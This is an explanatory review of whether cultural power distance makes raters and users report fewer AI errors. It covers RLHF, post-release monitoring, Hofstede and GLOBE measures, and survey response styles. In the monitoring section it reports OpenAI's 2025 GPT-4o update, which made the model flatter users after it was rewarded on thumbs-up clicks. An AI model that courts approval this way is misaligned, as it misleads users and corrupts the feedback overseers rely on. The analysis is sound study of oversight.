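# Power distance and AI feedback: do raters and users from more hierarchical cultures correct AI less often?

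## How human feedback trains and monitors AI, and where deference could distort it

Developers use human feedback, meaning people's judgments of an AI system's output, to train the system and to monitor it after release. During training, people compare or score a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind of answer they favour. After release, developers watch ratings, complaints and corrections for signs of problems. Both uses assume that people who see a bad answer will mark it as bad, which may be less true in some cultures than in others. Social scientists use the term power distance for how far people in a society or organisation expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. People high in power distance may be slower to contradict a boss or an expert. If they are also slower to contradict an AI, developers will undercount its mistakes wherever such people do the judging.

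### From judgments to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. That alone does not make a good assistant, because the model will also reproduce the falsehoods and abuse in the collection. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters, whom the developer recruits and usually pays, rank different answers. Second, where several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses these preferences to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would like any given answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward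 model, including on prompts that no rater saw.

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded choices. This changes little for the question of deference, because the model still learns from the answer the rater marked, and anything the rater thought but did not mark is lost.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from human trainers and a growing amount of AI-generated synthetic data among the material used to develop its models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, still describes human feedback as central to the later stages of training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) includes preference data in the training material for Claude Opus 5, and the website ConductAtlas reproduces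 a passage in which Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection". Anthropic's summary doesn't state how much weight these data carry in training or which countries the raters live in, so outsiders can't tell from it how many raters come from places with high power distance.

### What developers watch after release

Once a model is public, its users take over much of the judging. They click thumbs up or down, file complaints, or argue with the model in the conversation. Some of this feedback is used in training. Anthropic, for example, states that it may train on chats that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons.

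An episode at OpenAI shows what can happen when the same kind of feedback is used to train a model and to monitor it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such trials also measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. Culture plays no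 part in this account, but approval that users gave too easily served both as a training target and as evidence that the training had worked.

Users also rarely click the thumbs buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sampled 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, who held about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. The study could assess about two thirds of those conversations from the sentiment of users' follow-up messages, but got far less data from the buttons. A developer who relies on the buttons gets feedback from a small, self-selected group and has to guess what it means when other users don't click.

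### One wrong answer and the ways to object to it

Suppose someone asks why a central bank raised interest rates, and the AI answers that the rise in rates forced inflation up. In fact, high inflation forced the bank to raise rates. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this swap of cause and effect as an example of the planted errors in its experiments, which are mistakes that researchers put into answers on purpose. The sentence still reads well, which makes it a fair test. A person who spots the mistake can object in several ways.

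| Form of objection | Who can make it | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the other answer | A rater, or a user who sees two answers side by side | One answer beat another, for unknown reasons |
| A low rating or thumbs down | A rater or a user | Someone was dissatisfied |
| A flag or complaint | A rater or a user | The kind of problem, sometimes with a comment |
| A rewrite | Usually a rater | What the answer should have been |
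| A reply in the conversation | A user | Anything from "that is wrong" to a full correction |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts users' negative replies into four kinds, some milder than others. The user may rephrase the question, ask for clarification, say that the answer is wrong, or say so and supply the correction. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages at later turns contained feedback, though little of it was positive. People therefore often object to AI without being asked, but their objections may not reach the developer. When GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, searched the same conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

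These forms of feedback require very different degrees of open disagreement. A rater who picks the better of two answers from the same AI doesn't have to contradict it, because the task requires a choice and both answers are the AI's. Deference gives this rater no reason to pick the wrong answer unless it sounds more authoritative, which can happen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, though it does not link the error to culture. Someone who rewrites an answer or bluntly corrects it, however, has to assert that the AI is wrong and that they know better. If power distance suppresses objections at all, it should suppress rewrites and blunt corrections more than it shifts choices between two answers.

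### Noticing a mistake and reporting it

To object to an error, a person must notice it and then report it. The noticing rate is the share of errors a person notices, and the reporting rate is the share of noticed errors that the person reports. The developer sees only the product of the two rates, which is the share of all errors that the person reports.

In a hypothetical example, three groups each read answers containing 100 planted errors. Group A notices 60 and reports half of them, or 30. Group B also notices 60 but reports only a quarter, or 15. Group C notices 30 and reports half, which is also 15. A developer who sees only the reports can't tell groups B and C apart, even though B needs an easier way to speak up and C needs more time or expertise.

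The hypothesis about power distance concerns group B. Deference could also produce a group C, since someone who sees the AI as an authority may never check its answer. This is over-reliance, meaning following an automated system when it is wrong, and an outcome count alone does not separate it from reluctance to correct a noticed error. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators corrected labels that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the wrong labels uncorrected. The paper interprets this as uncritical trust, but annotators who noticed the mistakes and let them pass would have produced the same result. The finding also doesn't require a cultural explanation, since a favourable view of AI was enough to predict it.

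Language barriers can also keep raters from reporting errors they notice. For the five-country preference data in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the raters in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of the local language but had to read instructions and write free-form feedback in English. A rater in Milan might well notice that an answer about inflation is wrong but leave the comment box empty because writing in English is a chore.

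A rater may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people without an opinion gave an answer anyway, some of them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In their analysis of existing rating data, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are sound. That would include a rater who knows some economics judging an answer that gets cause and effect backwards, but the choice of a rater who knows none may reflect little more than politeness or chance.

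An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests how much is lost when users don't report errors. They had AI models revise 2,000 answers containing planted errors, with and without simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, while a larger one went from 86.3% to 95.6%. Objections from real conversations also helped, although the automatic measure of success in that test agreed only weakly with human checks. An automated judge may be a poor substitute for the feedback that silent users don't give. In real cases where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, the AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one.

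### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that power distance distorts human feedback is really a chain of claims:

1. People differ measurably in power distance.
2. Those higher in it disagree less when someone asks for their judgment.
3. They treat the AI, or the company behind it, as an authority.
4. They therefore report fewer of the errors they notice.
5. The gap survives into preference data and monitoring.

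Any one of these can fail even if the others hold. For example, questionnaires find differences between countries, but a country's average does not describe any individual rater, and a developer's raters are rarely representative of their country.

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), which describes the design of an AI meeting assistant, warned that asking people for their views might not get honest responses where power distance is high. All its participants were in the United States, so it did not test this. *In what style shall I confront them* found evidence that points the other way. It surveyed 686 people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states about how they would correct an acquaintance who had spread misinformation. The Gulf participants, whose countries usually rank well above Britain in power distance, were more likely to choose the direct style. What people say they would do to an acquaintance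 may differ from how they correct an AI, but the result is a reason not to assume how direct people will be based on where they live.

The most doubtful link is probably whether people see an AI as an authority at all. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* suggests that people high in power distance will quickly come to trust automated recommendations if they regard automation as authoritative, but its participants scored low in power distance, so this was not tested. *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents*, on consumer decisions, predicts nearly the opposite, arguing that status-conscious people resent an algorithm that decides for them. The answer may also depend on how the AI words its advice. *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling* treats power distance as something this wording can signal, as when a model presents its recommendation as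 the only correct one. Sharma and colleagues did find some users submitting to Claude, calling it "Master" and asking its permission for basic decisions, though such cases were rare.

Deference to the company could even lead raters to correct the AI more often, contrary to the hypothesis. Coyne describes one common conception of the rater's job as extending the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide. Under that conception, a rater who defers to the designers and knows they want errors found has good reason to report more of them. The effect then depends largely on the instructions and on whether the rater believes them. Marking an error in private also carries less social risk than telling a supervisor that the company's product is wrong, so even someone who reveres the AI might report its errors freely.

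Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors that differ at random from rater to rater tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a bias that many raters share does not. Checking whether raters agree with one another will not expose a shared bias, because it leads them to the same verdicts. Their paper is about stress among raters and presents a hypothesis without data, but the same reasoning would apply to a reluctance to object that is common to a whole workforce, so that reluctance could persist in the data. Developers could still detect it by comparing raters' verdicts with answers the developers have already settled, which would reveal raters who let known errors through.

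Few studies directly test the whole chain. Cross-cultural research on advice commonly looks at individualism instead of power distance, and *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* acknowledges that this is true of its own comparison of China and Germany. A seminar abstract from Peking University HSBC Business School, *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), reports "virtually no management research" that explains why trust in AI differs so much between countries.

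*Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* (Gupta, Parra and Dennehy, 2021) comes close to testing the hypothesis. It measured the power distance of 387 people in the United States and asked how likely they were to question the outcomes in seven scenarios, such as a banking app that charges a friend of another race a higher interest rate. Power distance made no significant difference to their ratings for either racial or gender bias, but collectivism and two other cultural values did. Because the scenarios described the unequal treatment explicitly, the study mostly tests what people do after they notice a problem, which is where the hypothesis predicts an effect. But respondents did not correct an actual AI, the questions about power distance concerned managers and subordinates, and the sample came from one country, so raters in Manila or Riyadh might behave differently.

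## What power distance measures, and what a country score cannot show

Gupta and colleagues measured power distance for each person. Most cross-cultural research instead uses a score for the whole country, usually one that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from surveys of IBM employees.

Stępień and Dudek (2021), in *Toward the Three-Level Power Distance Concept*, trace the term to the psychologist Mauk Mulder, who used it for the gap in power between a weaker and a stronger person in the same group. Hofstede applied it to countries. His usual definition refers to the inequality that the less powerful members of a country's institutions "expect and accept." But people can expect inequality without accepting it. A clerk may fully expect the boss to ignore objections and still think the boss has no right to. It is hard to tell from the definition whether that clerk would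 correct an AI.

### How Hofstede built the index

IBM surveyed its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973 and collected more than 100,000 questionnaires. It wanted a management tool, and Hofstede saw only later that the answers could be used to compare countries. As Hofstede (2006), in *What did GLOBE really measure?*, explains, he compared employees in the same seven occupational categories, so that differences between countries would not simply reflect different jobs. The power distance index (PDI) combines three of the questions:

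- How often, in employees' experience, are people afraid to disagree with their managers? Answers run from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom).
- Which of four styles of decision-making best describes your own boss? The index counts those who choose an autocratic or a paternalistic style.
- Which style would you prefer? The index counts those who choose a consultative boss, who asks for advice before deciding.

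The formula is:

PDI = 135 − 25 × (average answer on fear) + (% with an autocratic or paternalistic boss) − (% who prefer a consultative boss)

The constants spread the countries from roughly 0 to 100. Suppose that a country's average answer on fear is 3.0, that 45% of employees describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and that 65% would prefer a consultative one. The index is then 135 − 75 + 45 − 65 = 40, the same as the United States' score. If fear were more common and the average answer fell to 2.0, the index would rise to 65.

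LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* lists scores of 40 for the United States, 58 for Taiwan, 66 for Turkey and 77 for India. Scores range from Austria's 11 to Malaysia's 104, which is above 100 because Hofstede fixed the scale before adding some countries. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. India's 77 does not mean that 77% of Indians accept hierarchy, or that Indians are nearly twice as deferential as Americans.

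The power distance score is based partly on fear of disagreeing with a manager, so people in high-scoring countries would be expected to contradict their managers less. Finding that they also contradict software less would be more informative, because none of the three questions behind the score concerns machines, experts or anyone else outside the chain of command. Fear of disagreeing is also different from accepting hierarchy, and it should matter less when a rater can mark errors in private.

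### Other reasons a rater might stay quiet

Several other traits and circumstances could produce the same silence, and researchers easily mistake them for power distance.

| Explanation | What it concerns | Why a rater might let a wrong answer pass |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Accepting differences in rank | It doesn't seem the rater's place to correct the AI or its maker |
| Collectivism | Loyalty to one's own group | Objecting would disturb a team that the rater belongs to |
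| Concern for face | Public standing, one's own or someone else's | A correction could embarrass somebody, perhaps the rater |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unease about the unknown | A confident answer is more comfortable than an open question |
| Low national wealth | Money | The rater needs the work and won't risk a dispute over it |
| Plain obedience | Following orders, whatever one thinks of them | The instructions seem to ask for approval |

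If users trust an AI because it sounds like an expert, uncertainty avoidance may explain that trust better than power distance does. Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, reports that uncertainty avoidance goes together with belief in experts, while power distance goes together with income inequality and respect for elders.

Collectivism is harder to separate from power distance in practice, because countries high in power distance tend to be low in individualism, the opposite of collectivism. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) gives individualism scores for the countries behind sixteen languages. LibreTexts lists power distance scores for thirteen of these countries and regions, and the two sets of scores correlate at roughly −.7, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. France is an exception, with high scores on both.

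Much of this overlap comes from national wealth. Both scores correlate strongly with it, and Hofstede found that the link between them "all but disappeared" once he controlled for it. He also argued that differences that economic factors can explain don't need a cultural explanation. By that standard, a gap between American and Indian raters is not evidence about power distance until someone has ruled out income, which affects how much a rater has to lose.

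### Separating how things are from how they should be

Hofstede's index mixes descriptions of the boss people have with descriptions of the boss they want. The GLOBE project (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) asked about the two separately. Between 1994 and 1997, some 170 collaborators surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. In an "as is" question from the *Dimensions of Culture Questionnaire*, which uses the project's format, respondents rate on a seven-point scale whether people in their society expect followers to question their leaders or to obey them without question. In the matching "should be" question, they rate what people ought to expect.

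Across societies, the "as is" and "should be" scores for power distance correlated at −.43, so where managers reported more hierarchy, they tended to want less of it. Hofstede thought the managers could not describe their society without applying their ideals to it, so those who disliked hierarchy saw more of it. He was hardly a neutral judge, since the project set out to extend his own. The managers may also have described their society accurately and been tired of its hierarchy. Either way, a researcher who compares AI corrections with the "as is" scores and another who uses the "should be" scores could get opposite results, and both would call them an effect of power distance.

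Two projects can also use the same name for measures that disagree. GLOBE's "as is" scores for uncertainty avoidance correlated at −.62 with Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, so countries that scored high on one tended to score low on the other.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure a person's own acceptance of unequal power, called power distance orientation. Rao and Pearce, in *The evidence against power distance adaptation*, developed separate scales for values in society and practices at work, since someone can work under a domineering boss without approving of it. A developer could give its raters such a questionnaire and check whether those who accept hierarchy report fewer planted errors. The usual agree-or-disagree format is flawed, though, because some people agree with almost anything.

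### One company, half a century ago

Critics have attacked nearly every part of Hofstede's method. IBM staff were not typical of their countries, and LibreTexts' *Critique of Hofstedes theory* notes that only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents. *A critical discussion of Hofstede's concept of Power Distance* (2013) objects that the index uses too few questions, that their wording is culturally biased, and that some employees in countries where English is not the main language received the questionnaire in English. The paper also could not trace the source of China's score, a problem for anyone who uses it to explain how Chinese users treat AI.

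Treating nations as cultures causes further problems. LibreTexts' list still includes Yugoslavia, and it gives all the Arab countries a single score of 80, so it has no separate national score for raters from Morocco or Kuwait.

Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answered most of these objections. He accepted that nations are not the best units for studying culture but called them "better than nothing", since researchers usually have no others to compare. He defended his reliance on IBM staff by arguing that he only needed to measure differences between countries, and that similar groups from each country were enough for that. This works if IBM staff differed from their compatriots in much the same way everywhere, but they may not have. An IBM engineer in a poor country around 1970 was probably much less typical of the population than one in Chicago.

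Hofstede's best early evidence came from a business school in Switzerland, where he put many of the IBM survey's questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries. None worked for IBM and all answered in English, yet the major differences between countries reappeared. IBM's own culture and the translations are therefore unlikely to have produced those differences, though managers on an international course are also an elite group.

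Hofstede responded to concerns about the age of his data by arguing that the dimensions have centuries-old roots and that later studies showed no loss of validity. He also acknowledged that replications usually confirm most but not all of his dimensions, and that different replications confirm different ones.

Ashleigh Merritt's replication among airline pilots is one of the more encouraging for power distance. Country scores based on the pilots' answers correlated at .87 with Hofstede's, but only once Merritt allowed the questions to differ from the original ones. The result is good evidence that the ranking of countries reflects lasting differences, but weaker evidence for Hofstede's three questions. Using other questions also makes a close match easier to find.

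For *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* (2026), Yi wrote a new questionnaire with 40 statements about power among individuals and in the family, the workplace and society, and analysed replies from 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Britain and New Zealand. The highest possible total was 200.

| Country | Hofstede's index | Average in Yi's survey | Standard deviation |
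|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 81 | 128.4 | 11.5 |
| France | 68 | 124.3 | 10.3 |
| Britain | 35 | 120.8 | 10.6 |
| New Zealand | 22 | 115.3 | 8.7 |

The four countries rank in the same order as they did half a century ago, even on a different set of questions. Yi also concludes that the gaps between them have narrowed, but the data cannot show this because the new questionnaire uses a different scale. The paper's significance tests also don't match its averages. For Mexico against New Zealand, it reports an F statistic (the difference between groups relative to the spread within them) of 3.24, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply about 270. Yi reports no significant difference between France and Britain, but the same calculation shows a clear difference.

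When Yi split the survey sample by city and sex, the groups differed a good deal over whether children should learn not to question their parents' authority, with averages from 2.6 to 4.0 out of 5. Average respect for people with higher education ranged only from 2.8 to 3.1. If people defer to an AI because it seems learned, and not because it seems to outrank them, deference to AI could vary much less between countries than the index suggests.

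### Why a country's score does not describe its people

Hofstede never meant the index to apply to individuals. He first tried to analyse the IBM answers person by person, but recalls finding that they made much more sense as country averages. Two answers can be correlated across countries without being correlated across individuals. In a country where many employees fear their bosses, few may want to be consulted, but the employees who are afraid need not be the ones who don't want to be consulted. Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, conclude that both Hofstede's and GLOBE's dimensions "do not exist at the individual level".

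Nationality also explains only part of how people answer. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) quotes Hofstede's calculation that it accounted for 4.2% of the variance. Yi's averages and standard deviations imply a much larger share, about 19%. Yi's figure is probably higher partly because adding up answers to 40 statements reduces the effect of random variation in single answers, and because Yi picked countries from both ends of Hofstede's ranking.

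Individual scores overlap heavily between countries. If Yi's scores follow a bell curve within each country, a randomly chosen Briton would score higher than a randomly chosen French person about 41% of the time, and a New Zealander would outscore a Mexican nearly one time in five. Scores also vary with where people live within a country. Bristol's average was slightly higher than Paris's, although Hofstede's index puts France 33 points above Britain.

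The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern across groups. In an invented example, a developer gives raters in three countries answers that contain 100 planted errors.

| Country | Share of raters who accept hierarchy | Errors reported by raters who accept it | Errors reported by raters who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50% | 45 | 45 |
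| C | 80% | 30 | 30 |

Across the countries, the more raters accept hierarchy, the fewer errors they report, without exception. Yet within each country, raters who accept hierarchy report exactly as many errors as those who reject it, so something else must explain the difference between countries. Perhaps raters in country C earn a fixed amount per answer and have to hurry, while those in country A earn an hourly wage. Recruiting less deferential people in country C would not increase the number of reports, but paying raters there by the hour might double it.

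Putting all the raters into one dataset would not remove the problem, because most of those who accept hierarchy live in country C and would still appear to report less. The developer has to compare raters within the same country, doing the same task for the same pay. The fallacy can also hide a real effect. If deferential raters did report less, but the countries with many of them also paid better, the country averages might show no relation.

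### What sixteen languages can show

Fukui's study found a correlation between Hofstede's index and the behaviour of AI models, but it did not measure people. Each simulation placed ten AI agents in a residential facility under an authority figure, in a story that became steadily more coercive. Fukui varied how many of the agents had instructions to refuse harm and protect the vulnerable, and ran the simulations in sixteen languages. Fukui used an index based on word counts and text markers to measure what the study calls dissociation, in which agents speak protectively and withdraw into private monologue. In fifteen of the languages, dissociation rose as more agents received the instructions.

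The rise tended to be steeper in languages from countries with high power distance. The correlation was .474 (p = .064), meaning that unrelated numbers would produce one at least this strong about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.03 to .79, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one. Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported because the correlation passed a preset threshold of .3, but with sixteen data points, unrelated numbers pass that threshold about one time in eight.

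Fukui chose the languages for their spread on individualism, and formed the power distance hypothesis after a first round of simulations showed that power distance predicted the results better. The final analysis includes that first round, so it is not an independent test of the hypothesis. The paper is also inconsistent about what the figure describes, since the abstract ties it to whether the instructions made the group's behaviour worse, which is a different outcome from dissociation.

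A single country also had to represent each language. English received the scores of the United States, although plenty of English text comes from India, which is 37 points higher on power distance. Spanish has the individualism score of Spain, whose power distance index is 57, compared with 81 for Mexico. With so few data points, a handful of choices like these could noticeably raise or lower the correlation.

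A correlation across fewer countries must be stronger before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To reach the conventional threshold of p < .05, it must be at least .50 with sixteen countries, .63 with ten and .95 with four. A comparison of raters in the United States, Taiwan, Turkey and India would reach that threshold only if the four countries' averages fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against their power distance scores. Even then, power distance might not be the cause, because ranking the four countries by income per person reverses their order on power distance.

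## Agreement and extreme answers in cross-national surveys

Survey research offers the most evidence on whether people high in power distance disagree less when asked for their judgment. For decades, researchers have asked the same questions in dozens of countries, and people in some countries answer more positively than people elsewhere, whatever the topic. Researchers call such habits response styles. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with or approve items regardless of their content, and disacquiescence is the tendency to disagree with them regardless of content. Extreme response style is the tendency to choose the end points of a rating scale, and middle response style is the tendency to choose its midpoint. If power distance makes people reluctant to disagree, countries that score high on it should show more acquiescence. Some studies find this, but one of the best known finds the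 reverse.

### Telling a habit of agreeing from an opinion

A person who agrees with ten statements may believe all ten or may have a habit of agreeing. To distinguish the two, researchers either combine items on many unrelated subjects or include statements that contradict each other. In the invented example below, three people rate three statements and their opposites from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One pair might be "A good manager consults the staff" and "A good manager decides alone".

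| Person | Answers to the three pairs | Agree (4 or 5) | Disagree (1 or 2) | End points (1 or 5) | Middle (3) | Pairs where the person agrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 1, 4 and 2, 5 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| B | 4 and 4, 5 and 4, 4 and 3 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| C | 3 and 3, 3 and 2, 4 and 3 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 67% | 0 of 3 |

A has strong and consistent opinions, B agrees with almost everything, and C avoids taking sides. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) calculates the four styles as the percentages shown here. Some researchers subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, which gives 0 points for A and 83 for B. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) instead averages all the answers without reversing any, which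 gives 3.0 for both A and C, and 4.0 for B.

A and B both agree with the first statement of every pair, so without the opposite statements they would look equally acquiescent. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, add that if all the items point the same way, researchers can't separate acquiescence from extreme responding either.

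### Does power distance go with more agreement or less?

Johnson, Kulesa, Cho and Shavitt (2005), in *The relation between culture and response styles*, analysed answers from about 18,000 employees in 19 countries. They counted agreement with both a statement and its opposite as acquiescence. Higher power distance was associated with more extreme answers but less acquiescence. Harzing (2006), in *Response styles in cross-national mail survey research*, compared 26 countries and found that higher power distance was associated with more extreme answers and more acquiescence.

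The largest study, Krautz and Hoffmann's *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure* (2019), supports Harzing's finding. They analysed answers from 236,089 consumers in 30 countries and concluded that power distance explains differences in acquiescence better than Hofstede's other dimensions, especially where uncertainty avoidance is also high. Peter Smith's earlier *Acquiescent response bias as an aspect of cultural communication style* (2004) used seven published surveys, each covering at least 34 countries, and instead found more acquiescence where GLOBE's scores showed more collectivist behaviour and a stronger wish to avoid uncertainty.

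| Study | Countries | Measure of acquiescence | What went with more acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 2004 | 34 or more per survey | Average answer across unrelated items, none reversed | Collectivism, uncertainty avoidance |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2005 | 10 of the 19 | Agreeing with both of two opposite statements | Low power distance, collectivism, low uncertainty avoidance, low national income |
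| Harzing, 2006 | 26 | Tendency to give positive answers | High power distance, collectivism, uncertainty avoidance |
| Krautz and Hoffmann, 2019 | 30 | A measure that needs no added, unrelated items | High power distance |

The conflict may arise because the studies count different things as agreement. Johnson's team counted only people who contradicted themselves, so someone with strong opinions, like A, would not count. Krautz and Hoffmann designed their measure for short questionnaires, and it relies on questions the survey already asks. If consumers in more hierarchical countries really are keener on the things the survey asks about, the measure may count some of that enthusiasm as acquiescence.

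The 2009 study by Harzing and colleagues shows how large this problem can be. Students rated how important features such as "have friendly colleagues who help each other" would be in their ideal job. On a five-point scale, 68% of the answers were positive and 10% negative. Much of that 68% is probably sincere, since most people want friendly colleagues. Countries may also differ in what people want from a job, and a simple count of positive answers can't separate such differences from a habit of agreeing.

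Self-contradiction isn't a perfect measure either. People may agree with two opposite statements because they misread one of them or because each seems partly true. The larger weakness of Johnson's result is that the team measured acquiescence in only ten of the 19 countries. Smith and colleagues point this out and suggest that it may explain why the results differ from the 2004 findings. With ten countries, one or two unusual ones can reverse the direction of a relationship.

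The consumer study has many more respondents (236,089) but not many more countries (30), so it can estimate each country's average very precisely but has only 30 averages to compare with Hofstede's scores. Krautz and Hoffmann tested six cultural dimensions at once, as well as combinations of them. Six dimensions form fifteen possible pairs, so with 30 countries, a finding about one pair, such as power distance with uncertainty avoidance, could easily be due to chance.

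The direction of the result is even less certain because countries high in power distance also tend to be collectivist and poor, and Johnson's team found more acquiescence in collectivist and poorer countries. A statistical model that includes all three factors estimates the separate effect of power distance from the few countries that break the pattern, such as France, which is both hierarchical and individualist. If French respondents agree less often for some other reason, it will appear that power distance reduces agreement. Two studies with different countries or control variables can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if people answer the same way in both.

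Smith's 2004 result may also be partly circular. Harzing and colleagues noticed that GLOBE measured family collectivism and uncertainty avoidance at least partly with agree-or-disagree questions, and that these scores correlated with acquiescence in other surveys. GLOBE dimensions measured only with scales between opposing words, such as "tough" and "tender", did not show this correlation. People who tend to agree with any statement would raise both their country's collectivism score and its acquiescence score, so the two would correlate even if collectivism had no effect on acquiescence. Hofstede's power distance index is less vulnerable to this problem because none of its three questions uses an agree-or-disagree format.

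These four studies make it likely that people in high power distance countries give somewhat more positive answers on ordinary rating scales. They are much weaker evidence that power distance is the cause, and the only one that checked for self-contradiction found the opposite.

### Poverty, schooling and political freedom

Fischer and colleagues looked for a general tendency to give high answers across questionnaires on anxiety, self-esteem, fairness at work, commitment to an employer and other topics. They converted published averages from these questionnaires to a common scale from 0 to 1 and combined them into one acquiescence score for each of 41 countries. They describe the results as preliminary.

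Poorer and less democratic countries had higher scores. The rank correlation was −.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and −.63 with an index of democratisation. Fischer and colleagues suggest that high answers could be "a form of compliance". People with few civil liberties may have good reason not to give negative answers to a stranger's questionnaire, in which case they would be answering out of fear of consequences rather than acceptance of hierarchy. The study did not test power distance, so it doesn't show whether fear or acceptance explains more.

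The general tendency was also weak. Fischer and colleagues found that the various measures correlated at only .096 on average across countries, so a country's average on one barely predicted its average on another. Smith's 2004 study had found correlations of .5 to .7 between surveys. The gap may arise because Smith summed answers across many items, while a single questionnaire on, say, anxiety mostly measures how anxious people are. The weaker figure gives developers reason not to assume that a country's acquiescence in one survey will carry over to ratings of an AI.

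*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) reviews studies in which acquiescence and extreme answers were generally more common among people with less education and lower incomes. Acquiescence also increases with mental load and is more common in telephone surveys than in paper or web surveys. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) likewise found that a general response style was weaker among more educated people and in richer and more individualist countries.

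These habits persist even when the questions are factual. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) identified a style of many extreme answers and few middle ones. It was stronger among people with less education and weaker literacy, and when another person was present or there was background noise. A rater working at a crowded kitchen table may therefore use a rating scale differently from a compatriot in a quiet office. Raters with more schooling than most people in their country may also acquiesce less than national surveys suggest.

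### Japan is not India

Harzing's results for Asia are hard to reconcile with a general Asian habit of deference. According to Harzing's summary, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), Japan had the lowest acquiescence, the most disagreement and the most middle answers of the 26 countries. Mainland China and Hong Kong had medium acquiescence, little disagreement, few extreme answers and many middle answers. India and Malaysia showed the reverse of the Chinese pattern on nearly every measure, and Taiwan fell in between.

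Power distance might explain part of these differences in agreement. Malaysia and India both score well above Japan, which has 54 on Hofstede's power distance index. But Japan scores above the United States, and Americans are quite acquiescent. Harzing and colleagues note that agreement exceeds disagreement in the United States by much more than in northern and western Europe, and by about as much as in southern Europe. Russian respondents often disagreed, even though Hofstede places Russia among the most hierarchical countries.

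Malaysians also differ too much from one another for a single national score to represent them. The answers of Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between those of Malays and those of people in China and Hong Kong.

ADP's *Response Scales Across Countries* (2021), based on the company's survey of employees, found the highest rate of acquiescence in Mexico, where more people than anywhere else chose only the top two points of the scale on every question about engagement at work. The highest rate of disacquiescence was in the United Arab Emirates. Hofstede's scores for Mexico and the Arab countries are only a point apart, so power distance would predict almost the same behaviour in both. However, most workers in the Emirates are foreigners, so the Arab score may describe few of the people who answered. An AI company that recruited raters there and looked up their country in Hofstede's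 list would have the same problem.

Results for a single country can also vary between surveys. *Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati, describes a survey of 20,000 people in ten countries in which Chinese and Indian respondents gave fairly extreme answers. Harzing had found few extreme answers in China. In both studies, Japanese respondents preferred the middle of the scale.

### Changing the form of the question

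Surveys may produce such different patterns partly because response styles depend on how questions are asked. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006) varied the form of the questions and found that the differences between countries were not stable.

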